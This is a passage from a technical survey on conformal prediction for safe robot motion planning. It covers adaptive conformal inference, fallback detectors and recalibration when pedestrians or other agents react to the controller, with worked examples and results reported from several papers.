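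λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

A high loss makes the robot more cautious. A wrong forecast that leads to no loss does not.

The proof needs a setting that is eventually safe, meaning that K consecutive steps at or below some value λ_safe keep the average loss at or below ε. The allowance of K steps gives the robot time to slow down or turn. The average loss over T steps is then at most

ε + ( (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K )/T.

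With λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.05 and K = 10, the upper bound on the excess is 0.015 after 2,000 steps, but 0.6 after 50. ACI always has a safe setting, the infinite region, but a robot in a crowd may not, since somebody can walk into it even when it stands still.

Lekeufack and colleagues compared planners on one recorded scene of a busy junction. Their controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The table shows some of the results.

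| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | yes |
| ACI, γ = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | no |

With ACI, the robot collided at all three step sizes tested. With the conformal controller, it collided only at the lowest of four. Some of the ACI collisions happened because the prediction regions adapted too slowly. Others happened because the regions grew until the robot had to stop, and pedestrians ran into it. The second kind may be an artifact of the test, because the pedestrians' paths were recorded without the robot present and could not change to avoid it.

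The conformal controller was faster in this scene and, with a large enough η, safer, but its guarantee does not explain why. The planner that ignored people collided even though its average distance was 4.06 metres, twice the target.

### Long-run averages and single missions

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. In a 50-step robot mission with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound allows eight misses. Even with ε and ε₁ set to 0.1%, the level that the union bound would require for a 5% mission risk, it still allows one. ACI corrects for misses only after they happen, so it cannot rule out the first one unless the region is infinite for the whole mission.

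Dixit and colleagues state their result in terms of probabilities, but it only limits the expected number of unsafe steps to a value above one, so the probability of at least one unsafe step could still be 100%. Unlike the time-averaged scenario guarantee, ACI gives no bound for individual steps that the union bound could extend to a mission.

Misses can also cluster, even when the long-run miss rate is on target. Suppose everyone in the square stands still for 32 seconds, or 160 steps. The forecasts are accurate, so the level rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If people then start to move and the errors keep growing, the region can miss 20 times in a row, for four seconds, before the level returns to zero.

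However, the miss rate can greatly overstate the danger of collision, because a pedestrian who leaves the region by moving away from the robot still counts as a miss. It can also understate the danger, because when the region is infinite, ACI records a hit even if a pedestrian runs into the stationary robot.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that ACI reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace mₜ with mₜ(1 + wcₜ), where cₜ is the cost of a constraint violation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is a weight, so a costlier violation widens the next region more. In the long run, the share of steps with violations is at most ε, and the average cost is at most ε/w. The proof assumes that the planning problem always has a solution, which a recovery maneuver such as emergency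 braking is meant to ensure.

In MountainCar, a standard control problem, the new rule reduced violations from 5.98% of steps to 1.53% at ε = 10%. Ordinary ACI with a stricter target of ε = 1% had violations in 0.89% of steps, with a lower average violation cost and slightly better task performance than the new rule at 10%.

Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot picking items from a conveyor belt, a task for which a long-run average is enough. Their controller, which adjusted the belt's speed, kept failed grasps within the 5% target and performed as well as a controller that knew the failure rates in advance.

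### Switching to a fallback controller

ACI reacts only after a forecast has failed. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) tries to detect unfamiliar behavior earlier. Ten small networks forecast a pedestrian's next position, and the spread of their forecasts serves as the nonconformity score. Conformal calibration on one random step from each of 100 walks sets an alarm threshold. If the spread exceeds the threshold, the car ignores the forecasts and avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second.

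The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, which should occur at about 4% of steps with familiar behavior. It gives no detection rate for unfamiliar behavior, because the calibration data contain no examples of it. Safety after an alarm depends on the assumed top speed and on whether the car can still avoid the reachable area.

Contreras and colleagues tested their system in 20 simulated crossings. In ten, the pedestrian walked normally. In the other ten, the pedestrian suddenly ran at the car, as if to stage an accident for insurance money. The system had no collisions, and in the normal crossings its car got past the pedestrian 60% of the time. A controller that always trusted the forecasts got past 70% of the time in the normal crossings but hit the running pedestrians. A controller that always avoided the whole area the pedestrian could reach never got to its goal. Because only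 ten crossings involved a running pedestrian, the system's true collision rate in such crossings could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The detector raised false alarms in 4.4% of checks and recognized the attack in 91.3%. All the missed detections came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction. With about five checks per second, the car relied on wrong forecasts for at least 0.4 seconds, during which the pedestrian could run almost two metres.

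The researchers also applied the detector to Trajectron++, a much larger predictor, using recorded city traffic. A false-alarm rate calibrated at 4% per step became 13.9% per trajectory. The detector flagged 91.7% of the trajectories in which a pedestrian ran at the car. Because the car followed its recorded path regardless of alarms, the test did not measure whether they came early enough to prevent a collision.

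## Recalibrating when other agents react to the controller

Adjusting the regions during a mission limits only the long-run miss rate. To bound the risk of a single mission when people react to the controller, the engineer can keep the controller fixed for a batch of missions, record how people respond, and update it only between batches. But each update also changes how people respond, so the data from the last batch no longer match their behavior exactly.

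### A radius that depends on itself

Recalibration is therefore circular, as described earlier, because a new radius changes the robot's plan, which changes how the pedestrian walks. Let Q(r) be the smallest radius that contains the pedestrian's whole path with probability 1 − ε when the robot plans with radius r. A radius is valid if Q(r) ≤ r. Calibration under the current controller estimates Q at the current radius, but the engineer needs Q at the next one.

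Suppose people swerve more when the robot passes closer, so that a robot using a radius of r metres needs a radius of Q(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r metres. The robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, and calibration gives Q(2) = 0.2. With a radius of 0.2 metres, the robot passes closer and people swerve more, so the radius it needs rises to Q(0.2) = 1.1. Further recalibration gives 0.65 and then 0.875, and the values converge to 0.8, where Q(0.8) = 0.8. Along the way, every second radius is smaller than the robot needs.

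### Calibrating for every plan at once

The loop is easiest to break when nothing around the robot moves. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) calibrate a neural network that draws boxes around the furniture in a room, so that a robot can walk through without collisions. Even so, the network may misjudge a chair from an unfamiliar angle, and the planner determines the angles, so a margin calibrated on one planner's views can fail with another.

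The method scores each calibration room by its worst view. For each of 400 positions, it computes how far the predicted boxes would have to expand to cover every visible obstacle, and the largest of these distances is the room's score. Calibrating on 400 rooms gives an expansion that is large enough from all the positions at once in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence over the calibration data. The guarantee holds for any planner that keeps the robot in space it has identified as free, because the score covers all 400 positions, whichever ones the planner chooses. If the robot looks from a point between them, the guarantee relies on the positions being close enough together.

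With the worst-case score, the boxes had to expand by 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres when Mei and colleagues calibrated the error averaged over positions. The robot recovers some of this space as it moves. If every view is correct, an obstacle must lie inside the expanded boxes from all of them, so the robot only has to avoid their overlap. Stamouli and colleagues use the same reasoning in their planner, which accepts a position if at least one forecast shows it to be safe.

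In 100 simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, while the averaged version missed obstacles more often than allowed at every target tested. On a real four-legged robot, 27 of 30 runs (90%) had no collisions, compared with the guaranteed 85%.

This method does not carry over to pedestrians. The engineer can examine a stationary chair from 400 positions, but a pedestrian crosses the square once, in response to one plan. Finding the worst response to each possible plan would require a simulator that reproduces how people react.

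### Recalibrating until behavior settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, let the other agents react and repeat the calibration. In each round, the robot drives with the current radii while the engineer records new missions. A conformal threshold q for each number of steps ahead then updates the corresponding radius:

r_next = (1 − γ)r + γq,

where γ is now a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. The rounds stop when the radii hardly change.

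The convergence proof leaves out the smoothing and treats each round as two maps. Calibration turns a distribution of missions into a radius, and the controller turns that radius into a new distribution. Suppose that moving the distribution by a Wasserstein distance w changes the radius by at most L_CP·w, and that changing the radius by Δ moves the distribution by at most L_MPC·Δ. If

L_MPC · L_CP < 1,

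each round brings any two starting distributions closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the rounds then converge to a single distribution that reproduces itself. With a product of 0.5, four rounds remove 94% of the initial distance.

At the fixed point, the calibration missions and the missions that follow have the same distribution, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies. It does not apply in earlier rounds. In one test with three agents and a target miss rate of 10%, the regions in the first round missed 71% of the time.

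The condition is hard to verify. L_MPC depends on how strongly people react, which the engineer does not know. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but their Wasserstein distance measures the average change, which does not guarantee that bound. If the error rises from 0.2 metres to 2 metres in 0.1% of missions, the average change is under 2 millimetres, yet the 95% radius can jump from 0.2 metres to 2 metres. The bound does hold for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the change in every mission.

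Binny and Dixit simulated two or three vehicles crossing an open area. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred. One-time calibration used 1,000 missions, and the iterative methods split the same number across four rounds. The table shows the results of 200 test runs.

| Method | Success, two agents | Misses (target 15%) | Success, three agents | Misses (target 10%) |
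|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Recalibrated each round | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated and retrained each round | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The paper reports that the success rate rose by up to 9.6%, which is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% (8.5 percentage points) with three agents. This gain comes from the version that also retrains the predictor in every round. In the same test, recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than a single calibration, though its regions missed far less often.

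The results also show that reactions can make prediction errors larger or smaller. With two agents, the calibration data came from a robot that kept no margin, so they probably included many close encounters that were hard to predict. Once the robot kept a margin, its regions were much too large, and it sometimes got stuck. With three agents, all of which used margins, a single calibration gave regions that were much too small.

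With three agents, the version without retraining seemed to have an unstable fixed point. When Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point, the radii began to move again, especially with little smoothing. A steeper version of the earlier example, Q(r) = 2 − 1.5r, behaves the same way. Its fixed point is still 0.8 metres, but each recalibration without smoothing moves the radius to the other side of that point and 1.5 times as far from it. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the three-agent test, the factor is 1.25 and the radii still diverge. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.25 and they converge quickly.

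A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point. Instead of relying on it, the engineer can freeze the final controller, including its radii, and test it on new missions.

### A margin for each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide a guarantee for every round. Their robot uses radius r to plan a whole mission at departure and follows that plan in a batch of missions. The errors give a data-conditional threshold q, valid for the old plan. They must then bound how much a new plan could enlarge the errors.

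Suppose that changing the robot's inputs by at most Δu at each step would move the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, by at most κ₁Δu at any step. The forecast stays the same, so the error grows by at most κ₁Δu. Under the new plan, the pedestrian's path therefore stays within a distance q + κ₁Δu of the forecast with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − β. This is the robust correction for errors that each grow by a limited distance, but here the change of plan determines the limit.

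The new plan depends on the new radius, so the engineer cannot compute this margin first. Suppose the inputs change by at most κ₂ for each metre of change in the radius. Then Δu ≤ κ₂|r_next − r| and, with κ = κ₁κ₂, it is enough that

r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|.

If q is at most r, the region can shrink. In that case |r_next − r| = r − r_next, and the condition becomes

(1 + κ)r_next ≥ q + κr,

so the smallest radius that satisfies it is

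r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

This is a weighted average of the threshold and the old radius. In the first example, with r = 2, q = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, it gives 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 metres, which is valid immediately, whereas plain recalibration gave 0.2 metres.

If q is larger than r, the same steps give r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which is valid only for κ < 1. With r = 0.8 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.6, the new radius is 1.3 metres. It must exceed q because widening the region also changes the plan, and people may react to that change too.

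In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first batch gave q = 1.31 metres with r = 8 and κ = 0.6. The next radius was therefore

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

Of this, 2.51 metres is margin for the change of plan. If q had stayed at 1.31, each later update would have removed 62.5% of the remaining gap, and the radius would never have fallen below 1.31. By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 metres, so q must have fallen as well.

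### Tests with a pedestrian and with quadcopters

In the car–pedestrian test, a simulated car planned a five-second drive past a pedestrian, who moved away from it at up to one metre per second, depending on the distance between them. The forecast left out this reaction by design. Each batch had 1,000 missions, and the target was 90%.

Ordinary recalibration started with a wide radius and replaced it with the threshold measured while the car kept its distance. The car then came closer, and the new region contained almost none of the pedestrian's paths. Coverage recovered only once the radius stabilized. Recalibration with the margin kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only at the start, allowed a more efficient route, but its coverage was also close to zero.

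Coverage collapsed so completely partly because the simulated pedestrians moved almost identically. Apart from their reaction to the car, their random motion over the five seconds adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres in each direction, so a region too small for one of them is too small for almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly.

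In the quadcopter test, one aircraft flew among five others controlled by learned policies. With the margin rule, the radius fell from eight metres to about one, and the aircraft's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. However, there were no collisions under any rule, including ordinary recalibration, so this test does not show that the margin was necessary. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions in a group where all the aircraft did so, and hardly reacted when the margin changed. With 100 test runs per batch, a collision rate of up to 3% could also have gone unnoticed.

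The calibration in this test computed a separate threshold for each of the five aircraft and used the largest, which does not guarantee 90% coverage for all five together. Calibrating a single score for all five would provide that guarantee. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%, probably because the method's correction for unrepresentative calibration data was conservative. With 200 missions, the method selected the 198th smallest error, while an exact correction would have selected the 188th.

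### What the margin rule requires

The engineer has to know how sensitive people are to the robot's plan. The paper gives a formula for this sensitivity, κ₁, but the formula compounds the possible reaction at every step. For the car–pedestrian test, it gives about 190 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity, even if the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 metres apart. But this pedestrian's reaction never exceeds one metre per second, so two versions of a five-second walk cannot end more than ten metres apart.

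Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the constants from runs with several different radii and using the steepest change observed. The chance that the estimate is too low then adds to β. Such runs can also miss a reaction that begins only at closer range, since people who ignore a robot two metres away may jump aside at one metre.

The constant κ₂ exists only if the plan changes gradually with the radius. The paper proves this for convex planning problems under some regularity conditions. In the open square, a slightly larger radius can make the robot switch from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind, and no finite κ₂ covers such a jump. A second version of the method avoids κ₂ by testing candidate radii. For each one, it computes the new plan, measures the actual change Δu, and checks that the radius is at least q + κ₁Δu. This handles jumps, but it requires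 solving the planning problem many times per update.

The first policy must already be safe, because nothing else protects the first batch of missions. It can use a radius wide enough for any behavior, such as the eight metres in the quadcopter test, but a robot in a busy square may find no plan that stays that far from everybody.

The confidence level applies to each update separately. With β = 5%, as in both tests, the method guarantees only a 36% chance that 20 updates in a row are all valid (0.95²⁰). Reducing β to 0.25% raises this to 95% and makes the method only slightly more conservative. With 1,000 missions, it would select the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

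Each mission is also open-loop with respect to the pedestrian, so the region must cover the error of a forecast made at departure. If the robot replanned during the mission, its inputs would depend on what the pedestrian did, and the comparison between two fixed plans would no longer apply.

The radius does not have to converge for each update to be safe, but a designer would want it to settle. The paper proves convergence only for κ < 1/3. Apart from sampling error, its bound on the distance to the fixed point is multiplied by 2κ/(1 − κ) at each update. The quadcopter test used κ = 0.6, which makes this factor 3, so the theorem does not explain why the radius settled in that test.

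That factor is the worst case for a region that has to grow. For a region that has to shrink, the worst case is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 at κ = 0.6. If the thresholds were exact, a radius that started above the fixed point would never fall below it, and would converge for any κ below 1. With a finite batch, sampling error can push the radius below the fixed point, and the larger factor for growing regions then applies.

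### Feedback controllers and robot teams

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the margin rule to controllers that compute each input from the robot's current state. Here the uncertainty is the error of a learned model of the robot's own dynamics. The controller allows for an error of up to r, but r affects which states the robot visits and so which errors it encounters.

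One of the paper's examples shows how calibrating once can make a safe system unsafe. The learned model has the direction of the input's effect backwards. In every calibration run, the system moves away from the edge of the safe set. The new controller then allows for the measured model error by applying an input that the model predicts will push the system further from the edge, but the input actually pushes it across. The paper prevents such failures by limiting how much the model error can grow with each update. Its dynamics are deterministic and its guarantee averages only over starting states, so the guarantee does not cover pedestrians with varying intentions.

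*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) computes one score per mission for each type of robot in a team. If at least four of five robots must keep their tracking errors within a limit, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. Because each mission gives a single score per type, the robots within a mission can depend on one another, as long as the missions are independent. One type's margin also affects how the other types move, so each type's new margin must be at least its threshold plus a sensitivity constant times the overall change in all the margins. If no margins meet these conditions, the team returns to its conservative initial margins. The method still needs known sensitivity constants and safe initial margins.

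### Calculating the shift from the two policies

If the engineer knows the probabilities with which the old and new policies choose their inputs, weighting can replace the sensitivity constants. The probability of a recorded mission is a product of the controller's probabilities of choosing each input and people's probabilities of responding as they did. If people respond to the same movements in the same way as before, their unknown probabilities cancel in the ratio of new to old. The weight of a mission is then the product over its steps of

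π_new(uₜ | history) / π_old(uₜ | history),

where π(uₜ | history) is the probability that a policy chooses input uₜ after everything that has happened so far. The engineer can use these weights in the weighted conformal rule. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also reweights the calibration data, to adjust for a policy that was itself chosen using data, and avoids setting aside another part of the data for this.

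The ratio is useful only if the old policy sometimes chose the inputs that the new one would choose. An ordinary MPC controller always chooses the same input in the same situation, so data collected under it may contain no such cases. The engineer would have to randomize some of the robot's decisions while collecting data.

Suppose the robot goes first at a crossing 10% of the time under the old policy and 50% under the new one. The weights are 5 when it goes first and 0.56 when it waits, so 1,000 missions have an effective sample size of 360. If each mission has five such independent decisions, the effective sample size falls to six. The margin rule uses all 1,000 missions whatever their length, but its sensitivity constant can grow with the number of steps as quickly as the effective sample size shrinks.
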